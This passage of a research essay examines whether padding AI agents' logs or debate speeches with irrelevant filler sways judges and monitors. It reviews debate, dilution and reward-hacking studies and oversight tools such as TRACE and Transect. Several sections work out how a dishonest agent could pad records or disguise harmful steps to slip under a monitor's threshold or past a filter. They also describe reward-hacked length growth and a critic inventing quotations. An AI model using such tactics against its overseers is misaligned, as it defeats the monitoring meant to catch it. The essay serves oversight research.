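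Xu's instruction named a single check that settles the question, so the judgment did not depend on a general impression that other details could weaken. Wood's checklist for auditors, by contrast, made irrelevant facts more influential. Xu did not test the instruction on long records, where a monitor would also have to find the value before checking it.

The threshold calculation is a reason to expect some benefit there too. Suppose only 5 of the payment-page agent's 110 calls send anything to an outside address. An overseer looking for stolen data could ignore the other 105 and set its threshold for a record of five steps. Its chance of flagging the theft would rise from 38% to 75%, while it would still falsely flag 5% of clean records.

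A narrow check misses problems outside its scope. Xu tested this with leaks that could appear either in the field the customer had asked about or in a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors told to compare only the requested field between two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks in the passing detail. Monitors told to block a session for any difference between the runs caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail, but they also blocked 75.7% of clean sessions.

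## What filler does to the judge of a debate

Pulling a judge's confidence toward 50% does not change which of two answers the judge prefers, but filler in only one side's turns can still change who wins. It might weaken the effect of the other side's strong point or of the speaker's own case. It might use up attention that the judge needed for the arguments. A judge who goes by length might also mistake it for a good case.

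Suppose the judge in the holiday debate moves halfway from their current opinion toward each new item, roughly as Lopes described. The judge starts at 50, and higher numbers favour Alaska. A strong point for Alaska, worth 90, moves the judge to 70. A weaker reply for Bali, worth 35, brings the judge down to 52.5, so Alaska wins. If the Bali debater adds filler before the reply, and the judge counts it as a neutral 50, the judge drops from 70 to 60, then to 47.5, and Bali wins. The same filler after the reply would leave the judge at 51.25, still favouring Alaska. Filler changes this judge's decision only if it comes between the opponent's strong point and the speaker's reply.

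Another judge might rate each debater's case as a whole and then compare the ratings. The chatter would lower the average quality of Bali's case and hurt only Bali. Similarly, smokers in a study by Weaver and colleagues found ten reasons to quit less persuasive than the best two alone.

### When a weak reply helps the other side

A weak argument can hurt the side that makes it. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, ran four experiments on how people's confidence changes after they hear both sides of a dispute. When independent ratings showed that a case supported its own side only weakly, hearing it often made people more confident that the opposing side was right. This happened more often when the opposing side had spoken first and made a strong case.

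McKenzie and colleagues propose that people judge a whole case against a fairly demanding standard, which can shift, and that a case below the standard counts against the side that made it. If a judge expects a reply that deserves 6 out of 10 and hears one that deserves 3, the shortfall helps the opponent. A strong opening presumably raises the standard, which would explain why weak replies to strong cases backfired most. Averaging cannot explain why a weak reply backfires, because if someone is 80% sure of one side and then hears a case that on its own would leave them at 45%, the average must fall below 80%.

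A judge who counts filler against the debater who offers it may be reasoning well. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) argues that weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it because listeners expect a persuader to use the best evidence available. Suppose that debaters have a strong point 80% of the time when they defend the true answer and 30% of the time when they defend a false one, and that they always use it. They would then offer nothing but filler 20% of the time when defending the true answer and 70% of the time when defending a false one. A judge who began at even odds should therefore give a debater who offers only filler a 22% chance of being right.

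This should discourage debaters from using filler in place of an argument. It may not discourage them from adding filler to a good argument, since a debater who has made a strong point has already met the standard. Also, the cases in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments were weak rather than irrelevant, and people heard each side's whole case in one piece rather than in alternating turns.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

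Most of the early debate experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a long text and the judge had not, to simulate the knowledge gap between an expert AI system and its overseer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the text write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

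*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes a 2023 experiment that got better results than Parrish and colleagues had. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could show the judge certified quotations from them. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and is right half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Certified quotations and skilled debaters are both plausible reasons for the improvement.

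In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Each debate had three rounds of at most 150 words per speech, so the judge read no more than 900 words about a story of roughly 7,000 tokens. Consultants could write 300 words at a time, which kept the totals equal. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

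| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A simple program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

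Khan and colleagues also tried debates with only quotations and debates with only the debaters' own words. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the debaters' commentary to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate, apparently because it made the wrong answer easier to defend. Misleading commentary is not filler, though, and the quotation check doesn't prevent filler, because it confirms only that a sentence is in the story, not that it is relevant to the question. A debater could pad a speech entirely with verified quotations.

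Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong, and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. In 67% of these cases, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence, even though the transcripts were short, and in 9% the debate was hard to follow. (A case could have several causes.) Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of producing new ones. This filler arose naturally, and it did harm at least by taking up space that could have gone to better evidence.

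### Longer speeches

Khan and colleagues set the word limit because their AI judge favoured long speeches. They ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated after being told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debaters earned higher ratings when they wrote more. Part of that advantage may have been fair, because longer speeches had room for more evidence.

Length seemed to matter less to people. In a pilot experiment, Khan and colleagues compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350, where the extra words were again argument rather than filler. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length cannot have changed accuracy much. Of 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, nine found longer arguments easier to judge and six found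 no difference.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied length more finely. One model explained the true answer to a question, another argued for a common falsehood, and a third picked a winner and stated its confidence. They gave both speakers the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300, and measured the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts. For most of the five models, this share was lowest at 90 to 120 words. With longer speeches, it rose again for some models and stayed low for others.

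Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short speeches leave out necessary detail and very long ones overwhelm the judge with rhetoric. Their design cannot separate the effect of length from that of style, because they told the truthful speaker to be neutral and the other to be forceful and emotional. A higher length limit therefore gave the other speaker more room for emotion. The models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the same model played both speakers and the judge.

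Training can make a judge's bias toward long speeches a serious problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to play both a solver of maths problems and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, while a weaker model judged. In early runs without word limits, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. The model could solve nearly two thirds of the problems when training began, so the critic must have been persuading the judge to reject many correct solutions.

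The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess words. With these limits, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without a critic did. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The limits also left it less room to explain subtle errors.

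The study attributes the early failure to the judge's preference for length, but it does not report a test that lengthened critiques without changing their content. Longer critiques could also have contained more false objections. When the researchers later weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and accuse the solver of misreading the question while staying within the word limit.

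Liu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of length in a debate with human judges. In some of their detective debates, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to be longer and left the other side's turns unchanged. Judges chose the longer side 11.1 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3), which narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all four manipulations (length, jargon, logical fallacies and repeated appeals to an opening fact), the shift was 8.6 points and clearly significant.

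However, the added text gave a second reason to suspect the accused, with supporting facts, so it was not filler, and a judge may properly give weight to it. The opponent also could not answer it, because the opponent's turns were fixed. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and moved none away, so the effect may be larger than lengthening a debate would usually produce.

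No published experiment appears to have added irrelevant turns to a debate while holding the arguments fixed, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could take finished debates and show different judges versions with filler in neither side's turns, the correct side's, the wrong side's, or both. If filler lost the speaker votes, that would suggest that judges were averaging the material within a case or that the filler had disappointed their expectations. If it won votes, judges might be rewarding length or forgetting the opponent's point, and moving the filler elsewhere in the debate would help to tell these apart. If judges became less accurate when both sides padded, a likely cause would be that their attention had lapsed.

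Such a study would need about 390 judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%, and about 1,570 to detect a shift of 5 points. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants in total. AI judges could provide that many judgments cheaply.

### More rounds

Adding rounds also makes a debate longer. Khan and colleagues ran AI debates for up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the rounds went on, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

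Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds, but another of their analyses suggests the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing candidate speeches were during the debates, its ratings fell with each round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Weaker judges may instead lose track of a longer exchange.

Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates about code and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in the judges' performance. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and others (2024) extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and also found that changing the number of turns had little effect. Debate beat consultancy, but when judges could see everything the debaters saw, it had little or no advantage over judges answering alone.

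An added round did help a weakened judge in one study. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. This judge stayed reliable for longer when the solver could reply to the critic, but the reply brought no advantage with the normal judge. These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues' if the effect of an extra turn depends on its content. A solver's reply can expose an invented quotation that a weak judge might otherwise miss, while a fourth or fifth speech about the same story may add little.

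There is also evidence that longer debates can make the judge less accurate. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system for grading essays in which one model praises the essay, another criticises it and a judge gives the score. Adding a second round sharply reduced agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores. The paper suggests that this happens because longer debates bring wordiness, drift and contradictions, but it did not test these causes separately.

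The number of speeches in a debate may affect a judge more than the number of words. *Debatrix* (2024) tested judges on 100 debates from a debating website, 34 of them with eight or more speeches and 51 with at least 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 handled the long debates well but did worse on those with many speeches. A judge that analysed the debate one speech at a time did better on long debates with many speeches. GPT-4 is now an old model, and debates with more speeches may be harder in other ways.

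Even one additional speaker can make a judge check less. In the two pairings of models where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the rate at which judges verified the answer fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. These judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony and did not test it. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, so the judges checked less and gained little from the critics. One would expect similar harm from filler that uses up a judge's attention, although the critics' speeches were relevant.

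### Judges who already lean one way

Real judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the mainstream and sceptical groups each improved by about 7 points. With consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and people tended to become more confident whether or not they were right.

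Carro and colleagues also found that consultancy did not help their human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges that formed their own opinions first. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. When a judge is usually right, an argument for the wrong answer has more correct opinions to overturn.

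Filler might affect a judge differently if they already lean toward one side. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, so such a judge may read a vague or irrelevant remark as support for that side. The filler would then strengthen their first impression instead of diluting it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. Participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. They presumably read mostly relevant material, so this shows only that more reading can increase confidence without improving accuracy.

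In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-4 about topics they did not know well. They knew the model was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. Seeing a case for the other side can therefore help when the judge would otherwise defer to a mistaken expert.

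Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Participants who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to answer correctly. Long conversations may have confused them, but people probably also sent more messages when they found a question hard.

### Padding and obfuscated arguments

Padding is easy to confuse with the obfuscated argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a proof with 100 steps. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to name the false step, it has a 1% chance of being right. If it names the wrong step, the judge checks that step, finds no error and sides with the dishonest debater.

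The conclusion depends on every one of those 100 steps, so none is filler. In a padded argument of 100 statements, perhaps only three matter. An opponent who understands the subject can ignore the other 97, identify those three and explain which is false. The opponent has to use words on this, and the judge has to notice the explanation among everything else, but the flaw can be found. In an obfuscated argument, even a judge with perfect concentration could not find the flaw.

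In 2025, Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and does not have to find the flaw. The prover may then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. This repeats until the debate reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

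In the example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. A prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot show that any of these figures is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion. The honest side can therefore win without locating the error. The method's guarantee applies only if an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the steps are slightly off.

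The guarantee concerns how much the debaters have to work out. Irrelevant claims would not affect the calculation, because the conclusion does not depend on them. But the debate still ends with a judge ruling on a claim, and the proof does not cover cases where filler around that claim leads the judge to rule wrongly. The method might still reduce the harm from padding, because the judge rules on one small claim instead of reading the whole argument, but only if the debaters cannot pad their speeches about that claim.

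## Whether a dishonest agent could gain from padding

In Shanteau's bead experiment, two neutral pairs of beads lowered people's average belief from 69% to 61%. Suppose an overseer reacts to an agent's log in the same way, and flags the agent only when the overseer's belief in wrongdoing reaches 65%. A guilty agent whose log produced a 69% belief could then avoid being flagged by adding two neutral items.

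If every log contains the same filler, the developer can restore the original verdicts by lowering the threshold to 60%. Padding therefore helps a guilty agent only when guilty agents pad more than innocent ones, and in that case unusual length is evidence of guilt. The strength of that evidence depends on how much longer the padded logs are than the others.

Suppose honest logs average 110 calls, with a standard deviation of 40, and 2% of all logs come from dishonest agents. These agents add a fixed number of calls to each log, but their logs otherwise look the same as honest ones. If lengths are normally distributed, an overseer who looked only at the length of a typical padded log would reach these conclusions.

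| Calls added | Length of a typical padded log | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 1.13 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 150 | 1.65 | 3.3% |
| 80 | 190 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 120 | 230 | 90 | 65% |

Heavy padding would expose the agent. Padding that stays within the range of lengths seen in honest work is harder to deal with, because the overseer learns almost nothing from it and may still be swayed by it. That range is probably even wider for real coding sessions than for these invented ones.

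Who gains from padding also depends on what the overseer does when unsure. A monitor that is unsure does not flag, so padding that pulls its judgment toward the middle helps an agent with something to hide. A reviewer who approves only clearly sound work will reject anything they are unsure about. With this reviewer, padding hurts an honest agent that has strong evidence in its favour and does little for a dishonest one that would have failed anyway.

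### Why readers don't assume the worst

By one argument in economics, padding a report to hide bad news should fail. If readers assume the worst about complicated reports, the best firms will write simply to avoid being mistaken for worse ones. The best of the remaining firms then have the same reason to write simply. This continues until only the worst firms have any reason to write complicated reports, and those reports no longer fool anyone.

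*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this with 294 people who played 30 rounds of a game. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and a receiver guessed it. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. The sender could not lie, but could have the computer present the number as a sum of up to 20 positive and negative numbers.

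More than 72% of senders with a 9 or 10 used five numbers or fewer in their reports, while more than 72% of those with a 1 or 2 used at least 15. Senders gained by hiding low numbers, because receivers overestimated a 1 by an average of 1.2 and a 2 by 0.9. Some overestimation is unavoidable, since any wrong guess about a 1 must be too high. But receivers also overestimated numbers in the middle of the range when the reports were long, and they kept doing so even though they learned the true number after every round.

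Most receivers knew that a long report was a sign of a low number. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards for the average number behind the longest reports, their answers averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Jin and colleagues attributed the high guesses partly to overconfidence. About a third of those who took an arithmetic test thought they had done better than they had, and people who trust their own sum have little reason to adjust it downward. An overseer could similarly believe that long logs are generally suspicious and still trust its own reading of a particular one.

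The numbers in these reports were not filler, however, since leaving out any of them would have changed the sum.

Honest agents may also have reasons to make a record hard to check, which would make length weaker evidence of dishonesty. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (2023), a theoretical paper on product design, shows that the designer of a good product may complicate it so that buyers rely less on noisy information. Suppose an overseer trusts an agent but runs a check that wrongly condemns 5% of sound work. An honest agent would do better if the overseer dropped the check and relied on that trust.

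### Padding a good case by mistake

Honest people also pad because they misjudge its effect. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which presenters included all the favourable information they had, although mildly favourable items made evaluators like the whole offering less. The evaluators averaged the value of the items instead of adding it up as the presenters did. According to *Too much information* (2012), a press summary of the research, the pattern appeared with music bundles, hotel advertisements and scholarships, among other things.

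Professionals make the same mistake. Weaver and colleagues found it in the health agency's list of ten reasons to quit smoking and in an official list of reasons for young people to vote.

Presenters and evaluators may disagree about whether an extra item helps partly because they see different things. A presenter compares versions with and without the item, so it looks like a bonus, while an evaluator usually sees only one version. An agent choosing what to put in its final report is in the presenter's position, and its overseer is in the evaluator's. An honest agent could therefore weaken a strong case by describing every small thing it did well, so an overseer could infer little about an agent's motives from a long report.

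### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

The same averaging helps a presenter whose strongest facts are unfavourable. American rules require drug advertisements to mention common side effects as well as serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 people. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and the rest heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation.

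People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe (5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7) than people who heard the shorter list (5.62). The difference was small but consistent, at 0.285 standard deviations when six experiments were pooled (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). People may interpret a question about how serious the side effects are as asking for an average. But in two of the experiments, people who heard the full list also rated the overall risk of taking the drug as lower, which makes no sense when the only difference is that the drug has more side effects.

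People who heard the full commercial recalled more serious side effects than those who heard the shorter version (3.18 on average, compared with 2.78), so the minor side effects did not make them forget the serious ones. People who recalled more serious side effects thought the drug was more dangerous if they had heard the shorter version, but not if they had heard the full one. An overseer who could describe the damaging step in a log might likewise give it too little weight, so asking whether the overseer noticed it would not be enough.

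If people adjusted their opinion one item at a time, as Lopes suggested, minor side effects should dilute their judgments more when listed last. In a separate test with 200 people, the order made no significant difference. But printing the serious side effects in large red type removed the dilution completely.

It is less certain that drug companies profit from listing every side effect. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that the full list makes drugs more attractive, but they found no significant direct effect on attractiveness. They infer an indirect effect from a correlation between thinking the side effects milder and liking the drug more. The minor side effects were also relevant information, so these experiments show the effect of weak evidence rather than pure filler.

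### Long company reports

Companies have more freedom over how much they write in their annual reports. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) examined 55,719 reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004. Companies that had made a loss wrote about 20% more words than profitable ones, after allowing for size, age, industry and other differences. Among profitable companies, those with longer reports were less likely to keep up their earnings.

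This could mean that managers were burying bad news, or only that bad news takes longer to explain. Li found that the second pattern was stronger where executives held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to lose from a falling share price. That suggests intent, although the result was weaker for length than for a measure of difficult language. Earnings also explained very little of the variation in length. Most importantly, Li found no link between the length of a report and the company's share returns over the next four years, so investors do not seem to have been fooled, and Li calls the benefit to managers a puzzle.

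Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, make the same distinction for companies' calls with investors, where complex language can obscure information or convey information that is itself complex. Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price* describes research by Loughran and McDonald in which a report's file size predicted later market volatility better than standard readability measures did. Padding need not explain this, because a company with an uncertain future has more to explain. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, linked padding more directly to less efficient share prices, but the paper was withdrawn in October 2025 after a co-author could not replicate key results.

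Padding may mislead AI readers more easily than it misleads the stock market. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, into the filings of twelve companies and asked a language model for an investment judgment. They then lengthened the unrelated text around it from 2,000 tokens to 128,000. At 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was indistinguishable from that of inserting neutral text. Even at 128,000 tokens, the model could give the facts for all twelve companies when asked directly.

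Liu and Liu also varied the severity of the risk across seven levels. In full-length filings, the model's judgments covered a range 5.6 times narrower than in short ones, but its ranking of the risks degraded much less. This resembles a pull toward the middle, which a company with a serious risk to report could strengthen by filing a longer document.

The result held in an exploratory test with twenty complete filings, where removing a real disclosure barely changed the model's judgment. Stronger models withstood more padding, and the largest open model still responded by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. Liu and Liu describe the draft as very preliminary. The test also used weak evidence, a paragraph that changes a probability by about three points, and a monitor might well react differently to stronger evidence such as a stolen password.

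### Padding that nobody intends

If overseers give higher ratings to longer answers, training on those ratings will make an AI agent's answers longer, whether or not the agent plans to deceive anyone by padding them.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. On one set of questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. On two other sets, 27% and 53% remained.

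They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On the first set of questions, the resulting model beat its untrained version in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the normally trained model (58%). AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured length, but length can't be the whole explanation, because taking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave even longer answers that won only 48% of the time. Training for length apparently also changed what the answers contained.

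Those were small models from 2023, but answers still get longer during training. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) gives a clear example from a system that names emotions. The system's score ignored synonyms and rewarded matches with the correct answer, so every extra word was another chance of a match, with no penalty. The model produced long lists of emotions until the researchers penalized length.

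An agent could still gain from padding when answers are scored against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but no more of those that required something to be absent. The study does not establish that the criteria caused the growth, though a list that mostly rewards mentioning things gives a model an incentive to mention more.

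Some of the growth in answer length may be useful. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial tasks with different AI judges. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 with every judge, and the researchers could not tell how much of this was helpful detail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) suggests that models can do without much of the extra text. It adjusted rewards based on each answer's length relative to others in its group, which reduced token use without making the models less capable.

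It is less dangerous for all of a model's answers to get longer than for only its wrong answers to do so, because an overseer can adjust to a general increase in length. Training could still lengthen only the wrong answers. If padding saves bad answers from rejection more often than good ones, a model that can tell them apart will get more reward by padding the bad ones.

If padding could sway judges, it would be a particular problem for debate. UK AISI has sketched a safety argument for a system trained by debate. The argument requires that no dishonest answer can score higher than an honest one when both debaters play as well as they can, and it assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Effective padding would weaken that assumption. However, the sketch concerns a setting where occasional mistakes do little harm, so padding would have to change a fair number of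 verdicts to matter.

### What padding could cost the agent

Padding is risky for an agent because it may not know how its overseer will react. The monitors tested by Han and colleagues rejected more plans, including sound ones, as the plans grew longer, so extra steps would have made approval less likely. Hard-to-read reports can also lead readers to check other sources. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes research by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors given less readable reports relied more on outside information, which at least partly undid any attempt to obscure poor results. Readable reports, however, could lead investors to rely too heavily on what the company told them. An overseer faced with a tedious log can similarly check other evidence if it can open the files the agent changed.

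Padding also takes time and money, so developers have good reason to train agents to finish tasks in fewer steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that each additional claim in an answer could be false, and an overseer could catch a false claim. Routine commands carry less of this risk than explanations, but they may also do less to lower suspicion if overseers react to favourable details as Eilifsen's auditors did.

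Few studies have tested an agent that chooses how much to pad, and research on agents that evade oversight seems to have concentrated on other tactics. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' game, in which people had an obvious incentive to make reports longer and a button for doing so. Researchers could adapt that design by giving AI agents tasks in which some of them make a mistake, rewarding all of them for passing review, and comparing the lengths of their records. If the records with mistakes grew faster during training than those without, that would be the first direct sign that an agent can gain from padding.

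## Which features of an oversight protocol limit the damage

The most direct remedy for padding is to remove it before the overseer reads the transcript. The overseer then can't average it into the judgment or mistake it for diligence, and has fewer steps to search. In Kemmelmeier's experiments, dilution disappeared only when the irrelevant material was removed. But removing padding risks removing the step that matters as well.

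### Removing material before the judgment

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had a language model rewrite the prompt without the parts irrelevant to the question, then answer from the rewritten version alone. In one problem, Mary has three times as much candy as Megan, who has 5 pieces, and then adds 10 more. The problem also mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 70B used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. After rewriting the problem without mentioning Max, it gave the right answer, 25.

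Rewriting the prompt to remove unwanted text raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on GSM-IC math problems that contained an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. On 200 general-knowledge questions where the user had added an opinion about the answer, it raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored when the prompts contained no opinions. Asking for an unbiased answer without rewriting the prompt raised accuracy to only 71.7%. When the model could see both the original and rewritten prompts, it scored 74.5%, so part of the benefit came from the model no longer seeing the unwanted text.

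The rewriting also discarded useful hints. When a user's opinion was right, the ordinary model did better than it did with no opinion, and rewriting removed that advantage. The method takes extra computation, and Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages when copying them.

A filter for an agent's log could make far worse mistakes than this and still help the overseer catch a harmful step. In the earlier threshold calculation, an overseer that falsely flags 5% of clean records has a 24% chance of flagging one harmful step among 500, and a 75% chance of flagging one among 5. If a filter cuts 500 steps to 5 and keeps the harmful step with probability *k*, the overseer's chance of flagging it becomes 0.75 × *k*, which is higher than 24% whenever *k* is above 0.32.

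| Chance that the filter keeps the harmful step | Chance that the overseer flags it |
|---|---|
| No filter, all 500 steps | 24% |
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 32% | 24% |
| 10% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that the harmless steps left in the record look no more suspicious than the ones the filter removed. That would be false if the filter judged steps exactly as the overseer does. The filter would then keep the five steps with the highest scores, which would always include the most suspicious harmless step. The overseer could not lower its threshold, so the chance of flagging the harmful step would stay at 24%. To raise that chance, a filter has to use information that the overseer's impression leaves out, such as a network record of which calls sent data outside the company.

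It also assumes that the filter loses harmful steps by accident. An agent that knew the filter dropped test runs could copy the shop's passwords during one. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of undisguised harmful steps but only 10% of disguised ones. It still helps on average unless agents disguise more than about 73% of their harmful steps. But if an agent always disguises them, the overseer's chance of catching one falls to 8%, a third of the chance without a filter. A developer who had tested the filter only on ordinary mistakes would expect 68%. Training could also produce such disguises without the agent planning them.

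People who review very long records have little choice but to filter them. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that turns a long run into a timeline a reviewer can browse. They demonstrate it on a run in which an AI agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and called on other agents 79 times, and those other agents produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. Some timeline entries, such as operators' messages, come straight from the log. Language models supply others, such as labels for what the agent was doing at each stage, and every label links to the turns it describes.

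The links let a reviewer check a label, but they help less when a harmful step has no label that draws attention to it. Helpers are labelled by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did, so a dishonest agent could presumably get a harmless label for a helper by wording its request to sound harmless. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model's summary can leave a reviewer worse off, because it adds text to interpret, may sound too confident and can be hard to verify. They add that agreement between several models does not show that a label is right. A demonstration on one run can't show whether reviewers catch more misconduct with the tool than without it.

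### Keeping the record and adding a guide

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid deleting anything. Their system uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the compressor, reads the whole record followed by 16 extra tokens, which are not words but lists of numbers learned in training. As the compressor processes the record, those 16 positions collect information from all parts of it. The other copy, the reader, then gets the full record with the 16 results attached at the end, and estimates the probability that the record is unsafe:

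*S* = *C*(record, *q*₁ … *q*₁₆)

*p* = σ(*w* · *h*(record, *S*)).

Here *C* is the compressor, the *q*s are the learned tokens, and *S* is the compressor's output at those tokens' positions. The reader's internal state after the last position is *h*. The weights *w* turn *h* into a single number, which σ converts into a probability. Training adjusts the 16 tokens, a small set of weights added to the compressor, and *w*. It uses only a safe or unsafe label for each record, so the tokens have to learn what to collect without labels showing which step was harmful.

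With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE judged 91.6% of the records in the ASSEBench test correctly. The same model trained directly on the labels scored 80.2%. MAGE, a monitor that reads a record in order and keeps running notes of up to 512 tokens, scored 83.1%. On R-Judge, where records average only two or three turns, TRACE led MAGE by less than a point (93.4% to 92.6%).

Hong and colleagues also tested length on its own. They cut long texts into paragraphs of about 100 words, sorted the paragraphs from most to least relevant to the safety problem, and gave the systems more and more of each text, up to 8,000 words and beyond, so the added text was increasingly close to padding. The test measured safety rate, which fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE and from 78% to 55% for MAGE. Unlike in real records, the important material always came first, and the comparison doesn't include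 false rejection rates.

Another test used records in their natural order and separated three reasons why evidence can be hard to find. The table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B.

| Evidence in the record | Direct training | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
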